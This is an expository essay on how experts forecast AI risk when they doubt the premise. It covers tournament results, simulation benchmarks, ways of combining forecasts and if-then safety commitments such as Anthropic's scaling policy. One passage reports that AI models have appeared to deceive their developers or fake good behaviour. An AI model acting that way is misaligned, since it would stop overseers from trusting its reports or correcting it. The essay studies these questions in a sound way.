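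The method relies on the game-theoretic argument that if each team expects the other to study the question and report its best guess, then a team's own best guess is also a good prediction of the other's. But teams could also succeed by agreeing on a number in advance, or by all giving an obvious figure without thinking, so the rules have to make collusion impractical and lazy guessing unattractive. Karger and colleagues call the result a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict things researchers can measure.

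Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters who silently substitute a different condition. Suppose both teams read that AI surpasses people at most tasks and picture a better office assistant. Each team will predict the other's mild forecast accurately and earn the full reward. A forecaster who takes the condition literally will do worse unless she predicts that the others won't take it literally. Organisers should therefore ask each forecaster for her own forecast as well as her prediction of the other team's, as Karger and colleagues already recommend for long-run questions.

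Organisers can also pay for explanations. This reward doesn't depend on A either, and an explanation may reveal what the forecaster was picturing. But judges may reward persuasive writing instead of sound reasoning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its 2022 tournament explored bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

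### Running the same world twice

History can't be rerun, so nobody can check what would have followed from an event that didn't happen. In a simulated world, a researcher can change one event, rerun the simulation and score conditional forecasts against the result.

IARPA's FOCUS programme used this idea to study counterfactual forecasts, such as how events would have differed if a government had acted otherwise on a certain date. Intelligence analysts make such judgments whenever they draw lessons from a failure, but IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* says little research had measured how accurate those judgments are. The agency planned to begin in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. IARPA reports that hundreds of people eventually made predictions about complex simulations. Tetlock, Mellers and some of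 the superforecasters entered a team, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) put participants in teams of three, trained them on one of five simulations (such as the board game Stratego) and gave them 12 hours of analysis over six days. Each team answered 18 questions, six for each of three counterfactual scenarios. Participants first studied what had happened in the original run. They then drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

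Widmer and colleagues compared ten ways of combining the team members' answers. The best method included each person's first forecast along with the revised one and reduced the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people their teammates trusted increased the error by 0.0034, and giving more weight to people who were accurate about the factual outcome increased it by 0.0019. These differences are small, but the last is a reason not to assume that someone who knows what happened also knows what would have happened otherwise.

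In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had language models forecast Freeciv, a strategy game in which simulated civilisations compete. They copied a saved game, changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and scored the forecasts against what followed. As a placebo, they also tested one model with conditional wording that changed nothing in the game. Its average score was almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169 for the ordinary question.

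Researchers could use a placebo of this kind with experts. If a sceptic's forecast of unemployment changes when she is told to suppose something irrelevant, part of her response to "suppose AGI arrives" may also come from the wording. Lee and colleagues also tried the game on ten people, whose combined forecasts did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. However, the group was too small to show much about human forecasters.

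In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger version of *ForecastBench-Sim*. They played eight Freeciv games to turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. This let them score a forecast against a probability instead of a single outcome. To test conditional forecasts, they asked 24 models about an event, revealed one fact about the game's future and asked again. The right answer was the event's frequency among the continuations in which the fact held.

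When the new fact should have changed the forecast by more than five points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved by the wrong amount, and on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. The mean squared error after the update was 0.119, equivalent to being wrong by about 34 points. A forecaster who knew the event's true unconditional probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015, or about 12 points. Most of the models' error therefore came from not understanding the game well enough rather than from mishandling the condition.

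Lee and colleagues asked models how many people would catch the disease in a simulated epidemic, given an added sentence about a vaccination campaign on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But epidemics follow well-known equations, and nobody has such equations for a world with AGI.

Simulations can also make it practical to score forecasts on unlikely conditions, but this takes more computing. If a condition holds in 1% of continuations, 1,000 continuations contain about ten examples, and an estimate of P(B|A) from ten examples could easily be wrong by 16 percentage points. Running 100,000 continuations would give about 1,000 examples and a typical error below two points. A sceptic's conditional forecast could then be scored even if she gave the condition only a 1% chance.

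But few people have a reputation or a political cause at stake in what happens to a simulated civilisation. Although these exercises can train and test conditional reasoning, they don't show whether an expert will use it on a premise that threatens her own theory. To test that, researchers need real conditions that experts doubted and that later came true.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030.

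The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even though there were cash prizes for persuading others.

Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Those people also overestimated how worried others were.

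The format may have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and estimate the risk of extinction. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, while their earlier median for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. This looks like good evidence that both groups accepted the premise and raised their forecasts.

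However, the two questions measured different outcomes. The first was about extinction caused by AI, while the second was about human extinction without naming a cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same figures the two groups gave when assuming AGI. The two questions had different groups of respondents, so the match may be a coincidence. But the apparent increase could have appeared even if the premise changed nobody's forecast. Measuring the effect of a condition requires conditional and unconditional forecasts of the same outcome from the same people.

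### Four results that forecasters thought unlikely

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about what AI could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
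|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they weren't independent, since rapid progress in language models explains all four. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four.

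Forecasters overestimated progress in other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The tournament therefore gives reason to be suspicious of low probabilities for advances in AI, but not of low probabilities in general.

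The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. With only 38 questions, this is weak evidence, but it means that neither the sceptics, who give a low P(B|A), nor their opponents can cite their short-run record as support.

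### A condition that had already come true

A later study came much closer to testing a conditional forecast directly. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that someone would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under 13 different assumptions about what AI could do.

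One condition was that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the year's risk at 0.3% unconditionally and 1.5% if AI matched the team. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers then collected scores from virologists for comparison and found that AI had already passed the threshold. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

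Someone who forecast 0.3% unconditionally and 1.5% given the test result should have moved to 1.5% after learning that result, unless something else had changed. The Institute doesn't appear to have published new forecasts from the same participants, so we can't tell whether they moved.

The nearest evidence comes from a different group. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when AI had already matched the virologists. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. This survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which if anything should have raised the figure slightly.

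Several explanations are possible:

- The second group may simply have been less worried, and would have given a lower conditional forecast too.
- Some respondents may not have known about the test result, or may not have connected it with the question.
- The first group may have pictured an AI that could guide an amateur through a whole experiment, when the condition required only good answers to a test.
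- Forecasters may have expected better protection. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

If the third explanation is right, people silently substituted a stronger AI for the one the question stipulated, which is the reverse of the usual substitution. When the condition literally came true, it would have seemed less impressive than what they had imagined. This resembles Kahneman's experience of scientists withdrawing their predictions as soon as they saw the data, though here nobody recorded what the original participants thought afterwards.

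Parry and colleagues did ask their own respondents twice about another result. The research group Active Site was running a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not significant.

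Those forecasts make the 0.3% harder to explain. Before they knew the results, these respondents thought AI would more than double a novice's chance of success, yet their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was no higher than the first group's estimate without any assumption about AI.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their conditional forecasts had implied a change in this direction, since they gave higher risks when asked to assume that more novices would succeed. Assuming a success rate of 50%, for example, their median risk was 1.3%.

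Nobody had rejected the trial's premise, because everybody knew the trial was taking place. To test a doubted condition in the same way, the Institute could return to the 68 participants in its first study. It could tell all of them about the virology test and show a randomly chosen half their earlier forecasts for the case where AI passed it. If only the reminded half moved to 1.5%, the other half had probably forgotten their reasoning or never held it firmly. If neither half moved, the researchers should ask both what they had originally taken the condition to mean.

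### What a mistake about A does and doesn't show

Another condition that some experts doubted was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In 2025, a quarter of the Institute's expert panel put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 30% or less. In November 2026, an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. One event doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but the early date counts against it more than the event alone would, because 30% spread evenly over the years to 2040 is only about two percentage points a year.

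The proof is only weak evidence about whether the same experts were right about what would follow. An economist might have given AI a 20% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and added that unemployment would hardly change if it did. The first forecast now looks too low, but the second could still be right. Likewise, the superforecasters who gave an AI gold medal a 2.3% chance were estimating how soon AI would reach that standard in mathematics, and someone can badly misjudge that while understanding labour markets or governments very well.

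AI reaching a few milestones earlier than forecast therefore doesn't justify multiplying every sceptic's conditional forecast by some factor. If a correction for past errors is justified, it belongs in P(A). Raising P(B|A) requires evidence about consequences, such as how the rate of laboratory accidents changed after AI matched the virologists.

These surprises weaken the argument that a condition is too improbable to be worth discussing. A government that had ignored every AI condition superforecasters put below 5% would have ignored the gold medal. If a sceptic declines to estimate P(B|A) because she thinks A is only 2% likely, and A turns out to have been much likelier, there is no estimate from her to combine with the corrected probability of A.

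Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Someone also has to be responsible for checking whether these events have happened, as the virology test shows. The participants had expected that condition to be met after 2030, and they might have kept treating it as a distant possibility if the researchers had not made their own comparison with virologists.

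The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The organisers could ask the participants now what they would expect to follow if he did, and what AI they are picturing. If Bostrom does affirm it, the same people could forecast again before seeing their old answers.

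## How rejected premises distort combined risk estimates

A refusal is easy to see in one expert's answers, but officials usually receive only a single average or median. That figure doesn't show which experts declined to answer, pictured a weaker AI, or wrote down a number only to finish the form. These problems distort the combined estimate in different ways, and no single correction fixes them all.

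### When the doubters don't answer

Suppose a survey asks 100 experts how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives by 2030. Forty decline to answer, and the other 60 give an average of 20%. The whole group's average would be 12% if all 40 would have said 0%, and 52% if they would all have said 100%. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the group's average lies in that range.

The median is also bounded if 40 of 100 answers are missing, because the full group's median must lie between about the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the answers received. If more than half of the group declines, it could be anything. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the economists' survey of AI scenarios, so their answers don't bound the median for everyone invited, though most people who ignore an invitation are probably just busy.

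Experts who refuse to answer because they dispute the premise are unlikely to be a random subset. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that those who do answer tend to be more alarmed. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believed AI could change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. This selection probably makes a survey's P(A) too high. The effect on P(B|A) is less clear, because some doubters expect drastic consequences if they turn out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hold this view about strong AGI.

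Recording the reasons for refusals can narrow the bounds. Suppose all 40 decline because they think AGI by 2030 is at most 1% likely. None of them can then coherently give more than 1% to AGI arriving by 2030 and causing a catastrophe. If the other 60 put that joint probability at 8% on average, the whole group's average must lie between 4.8% and 5.2%. The same refusals leave the group's average P(B|A) anywhere from 12% to 52%. A survey can therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the group's overall risk from AGI but almost no information about how likely the doubters think a catastrophe would be if AGI did arrive. If an expert declines because "AGI" has no clear meaning, the refusal doesn't limit the joint probability.

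Analysts often try to correct for missing forecasts by reweighting. Suppose a short question answered by all of the 100 experts shows that half are doubters and half are believers. Fifteen doubters give conditional forecasts averaging 5%, and 45 believers give forecasts averaging 25%, for an overall average of 20%. Giving the two halves equal weight lowers the result to 15%. But this assumes that the 35 doubters who gave no forecast would have answered like the 15 who did. If they would have said 40%, and the five missing believers 25%, the true average is about 27%, and reweighting has moved the estimate further from it. Analysts should report this assumption and the bounds with any reweighted figure.

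### Answers under a different condition

Silent substitution usually pulls a conditional forecast towards the unconditional one. Suppose everyone on a panel gives A a 10% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% with A and 1% without it. Their unconditional forecast is 3.9%. If two-fifths of them overlook the condition and repeat 3.9%, the panel's average conditional forecast is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 3.9% = 19.6%

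The condition raises these experts' forecast by 26 points, but the survey shows a rise of only 16. The panel agrees on how dangerous AGI would be, but because some answers cluster at 30% and others near 4%, an analyst would naturally conclude that it is split.

Comparing each person's conditional and unconditional forecasts can expose some of this distortion. For example, a sceptic might give AGI a 2% chance and put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, both overall and if AGI arrives. Her figures imply that 98% of the risk comes from futures without AGI. She may believe that, perhaps because she worries about terrorists using weaker systems. If it surprises her, she probably didn't answer the conditional question as asked.

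The comparison works less well for outcomes that don't need AI at all. An economist can coherently forecast the same unemployment with and without AGI, so the analyst has to ask her what she was picturing. If it is too late to ask, the analyst can show how the result depends on the share of people who substituted. In the example above, the remaining experts' average is 19.6% if nobody substituted, 23.5% if a fifth did and 30% if two-fifths did.

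### Numbers with no view behind them

Some experts who find a question meaningless will still enter an answer if the form requires one. Suppose 80 of 100 experts have a view and all say 10%. Ten others write 50% to mean "no idea", and the last ten write 0% to mean "silly question". The average rises to 13%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, although everyone with a view agrees.

Placeholder answers don't reliably cancel out. If all 20 experts who gave them had written 50%, the average would be 18%, and if all had written 0%, it would be 8%. The median stays at 10% in every case, which is a good reason to report it, but it would also be unreliable if most answers were placeholders.

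Repeating a question a month later will catch experts who invent a new number each time, but not those who always write 50%. Asking for the risk over two periods where the answers should differ, such as within one year of AGI and within 50 years, may reveal more. An expert who writes 50% for both probably has no forecast. Letting experts decline to answer avoids much of the problem, provided analysts count those replies as refusals and include them in the bounds.

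### Why medians don't multiply

As with Carlsmith's chain, multiplying a group's median probabilities can mislead even when everyone answers the right question. The optimist and the doubter had overall risk estimates of 1.8% and 1.5%. Suppose a third expert gives A a 50% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance if A happens, for an overall risk of 5%. The group's median P(A) and median P(B|A) then multiply to 5%, but its median risk estimate is 1.8%.

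Averages have the same problem. The average P(A) is 48% and the average P(B|A) is 14%. Multiplying them gives 6.8%, but the average of the three risk estimates is 2.8%. The difference equals the covariance between the two judgments, which measures how they vary together from person to person. It is negative here because the expert who most doubts A also considers it most dangerous. In Gates's interviews, researchers who expected AGI were more likely to accept the argument that it would be dangerous. If the optimist and the doubter swapped their values of P(B|A) to fit that pattern, the average risk would be 10.7%, but multiplying the averages would still give 6.8%.

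The remedy is to multiply each person's two numbers first and then combine the results. Publishing the anonymous pairs lets readers check.

The group's P(B|A) needs care as well. A simple average of the three experts gives 14%. An alternative is to average their whole probability distributions and then condition on A, which weights each expert by the probability they gave A:

(0.90 × 2% + 0.50 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%) / (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.05) = 5.7%

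This method treats A happening as evidence that the optimist is the better forecaster, so it gives the doubter's 30% almost no weight. That is reasonable if skill at predicting A carries over to predicting its consequences. If it doesn't, the method discards sceptics' conditional judgments just when they become relevant. Researchers should state in survey reports which average they used.

Whether to use a mean or a median is disputed. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and argues that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 50%, which gives a median of 0.1% and a mean of 5.1%. The median better describes the most likely situation, but by the law of total probability, the analyst's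 own probability of catastrophe is 5.1%, and an insurer would have to base its price on that figure.

### Should anyone publish these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think better arithmetic can't make estimates of existential risk fit for use in policy. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before. Another is to calculate from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that forecasters in the 2022 tournament made especially little use of quantitative models for the conditional part of the estimate, which was how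 likely bad outcomes were if powerful AI arrived.

A good track record is little evidence that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. They differ only on very unlikely events, where the effect on their scores is tiny. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of her range. Silent substitution lowers estimates instead, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

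Their objection is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that it can't justify a burdensome rule with a number nobody can explain. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to forecasts of nearer milestones.

In the podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger replies that officials rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Officials who hold a hearing on AI risk, for example, already assume that the risk is big enough to discuss. He compares published risk estimates to surveys of expected inflation, which have given economists a common starting point since the 1960s. The comparison is generous to risk estimates, since inflation forecasts can soon be checked against actual inflation. Karger also concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that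 a policymaker can more easily act on an analyst's account of the mechanisms than on a "black box number".

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so the overall risk of extinction, which accounts for that effort, would be lower than the risk if nobody acts. An official who cancelled the deflection programme because the overall risk looked small would increase that risk. The commenter doubted that anyone could define "nobody acts" for AI, because companies make their systems controllable to sell them. Asking about one specified measure, such as a licensing law, would at least be clearer than asking about doing nothing.

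Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies most strongly to using a figure such as 5% to calculate how much a government should spend. Forecasts can be much less accurate and still help locate a disagreement. Both sides' forecasts for powerful AI in the 2023 adversarial collaboration may be wrong, but comparing them still showed that its arrival wasn't the main dispute. Readers can locate a disagreement this way only if P(A) and P(B|A) appear separately, with explanations. A single risk figure hides where the experts disagree and makes the misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor fear more likely.

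### Belief, plausibility and a half-seen die

A number such as 25% also doesn't show how much the expert knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes reporting an interval to show this. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and to estimate the chance of a star on the next roll.

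- The belief in a star is 1/6, because the evidence guarantees only one star.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the evidence rules out only two sides.
- Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen.

Lohn represents an expert's state of mind as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the certainty of catastrophe, and plausibility is that certainty plus ignorance, so the gap between them measures ignorance. Probability is the certainty of catastrophe divided by the sum of the two certainties.

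The concerned group's 25% in the adversarial collaboration could stand for belief, disbelief and ignorance values of [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone with almost no evidence either way. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could give probabilities 250 times apart even if both had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would differ only in their disbelief and ignorance. Nobody asked either group for these values, so Lohn's result shows only that this is mathematically possible.

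The notation records an expert who finds the question unanswerable as [0, 0, 1], so nobody has to invent an estimate for her. In the survey where 40 of 100 experts declined, if we treat each of the other 60 answers as free of ignorance, averaging all 100 triplets gives [0.12, 0.48, 0.40]. Belief is therefore 12% and plausibility is 52%, the same as the bounds for missing answers.

Lohn doesn't average, however, and his methods can give very different results from the same two estimates. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If it represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, they contradict each other in 29% of the combined weight (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20). Yager's rule counts that conflict as ignorance, giving a belief of 3% and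 a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what remains, giving 4.2% for both.

Lohn acknowledges that no rule suits every case and that some produce paradoxes. He also says experts may be worse at judging belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. Lohn thinks high plausibility figures might prompt stronger policy, but such figures can come from ignorance alone. Someone who knows nothing about a danger must call it fully plausible, and that is a poor reason to spend money on it.

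His simplest suggestion, which doesn't depend on the mathematics, is that officials ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, as well as how probable the outcome is. For a conditional forecast, both questions about evidence should assume the condition. A sceptic who answers "strong evidence against, because AGI is nowhere near" shows that she is still judging the condition, A, instead of assuming it.

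### Simulating the missing experts

Qualified experts are also hard to find. Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both a field such as biological weapons and AI development, and that few experts know enough about both. Some superforecasters may be able to stand in for specialists, but the participants doubted this would work for highly technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

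The third option is to have language models play the part of experts. They are cheap, and some studies have found that their estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. But a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If people say 10%, 20% and 30% and the model says 5%, 10% and 15%, the correlation is perfect even though each of the model's estimates is half the human one. Jackson and colleagues review other research that found that models favour well-documented situations and disagree with one another. They also warn of circularity, because the systems estimating the risk resemble those that pose it, and of policymakers' reluctance to trust the results.

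Replacing refusals with forecasts from simulated experts would be particularly risky. A model told to answer as a critic who rejects the whole question will probably still produce a percentage, and the data will contain a forecast that the critic refused to make. Researchers could test simulated sceptics against real ones who did answer, but a good match wouldn't show that the simulation works for those who declined, because they may think differently. Until someone persuades a sample of refusers to answer and compares the results, simulated forecasts should be reported separately.

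Jackson and colleagues also warn that more detailed risk models can give a false sense of accuracy. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current models assume that none are. The workshop's participants were more hopeful about rankings, because two models with different estimates of the total damage may still rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it.

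### Commitments that doubters can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. If-then commitments are an attempt to write such policies. Karnofsky (2024) gives their general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if necessary until those protections are ready. He calls X a tripwire. One of his examples is a model whose advice could give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to stop users from extracting that advice and terrorists from stealing the model.

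Conditional commitments are attractive because people can support them without agreeing on P(A), the probability that the tripwire will be crossed. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, presented the idea as suitable both for people who want a moratorium and for people who think it is too early to worry. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, expects doubters to see the commitment as little more than a promise to run tests. If a pause would cost a company $1 billion, a doubter who thinks there is a 1% chance of crossing the tripwire expects an average cost of $10 million, and may accept that to end an argument.

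But this also makes her agreement weak evidence of what she thinks would follow. She has little reason to study the "then" part closely, just as a forecaster has little reason to study a question that will almost certainly be voided. If a model does cross the tripwire, she may realize that she never thought the pause was worth $1 billion. The compromise also offers little to people who think the danger is already here, because Karnofsky concedes that tests can probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability.

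Thresholds have proved hard to apply. The ideal test, having novices try to build a real weapon with an AI's help, would be unsafe, so developers mostly use easier tasks. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes might or might not be. Explaining changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those results don't show that the risk is high either, and longer studies finish after more powerful models have appeared. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to act. The commitment was supposed to avoid a dispute about whether A would happen, but there was now a dispute about whether A had happened.

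Commitments may also change as they come closer to binding. Anthropic's policy had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. In February 2026, the company dropped that implied commitment and moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that it kept its existing protections but removed a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold in that area is AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

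In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that Anthropic revised the policy mainly to fix design flaws, and denies that a high present risk prompted the revision. He led the revision after joining Anthropic, and he is married to the company's president. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the required security in that time without something like a pause. Declaring a threshold crossed would have been very damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed one, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also argues that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued.

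Williams and Freund came to accept much of this reasoning, and prefer an honest revision to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding the public risk reports Anthropic introduced. The old policy also had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

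*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should behave as if they had signed the commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI appeared to deceive its developers or fake good behaviour, because models have since done such things. Nobody signed those commitments, and thresholds are easy to choose in hindsight. But the essay illustrates how a condition that sounds alarming in advance can be met without the response people would have expected.

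A commitment would hold up better under doubt if it included a plan for inconclusive tests, and if someone other than the developer decided whether a model had crossed the tripwire. Karnofsky wrote in a 2024 essay that long-run success would probably depend on outside auditors and regulation. Before testing begins, doubters who sign should also write down which result would convince them that the condition had been met and whether they would then still support the pause.
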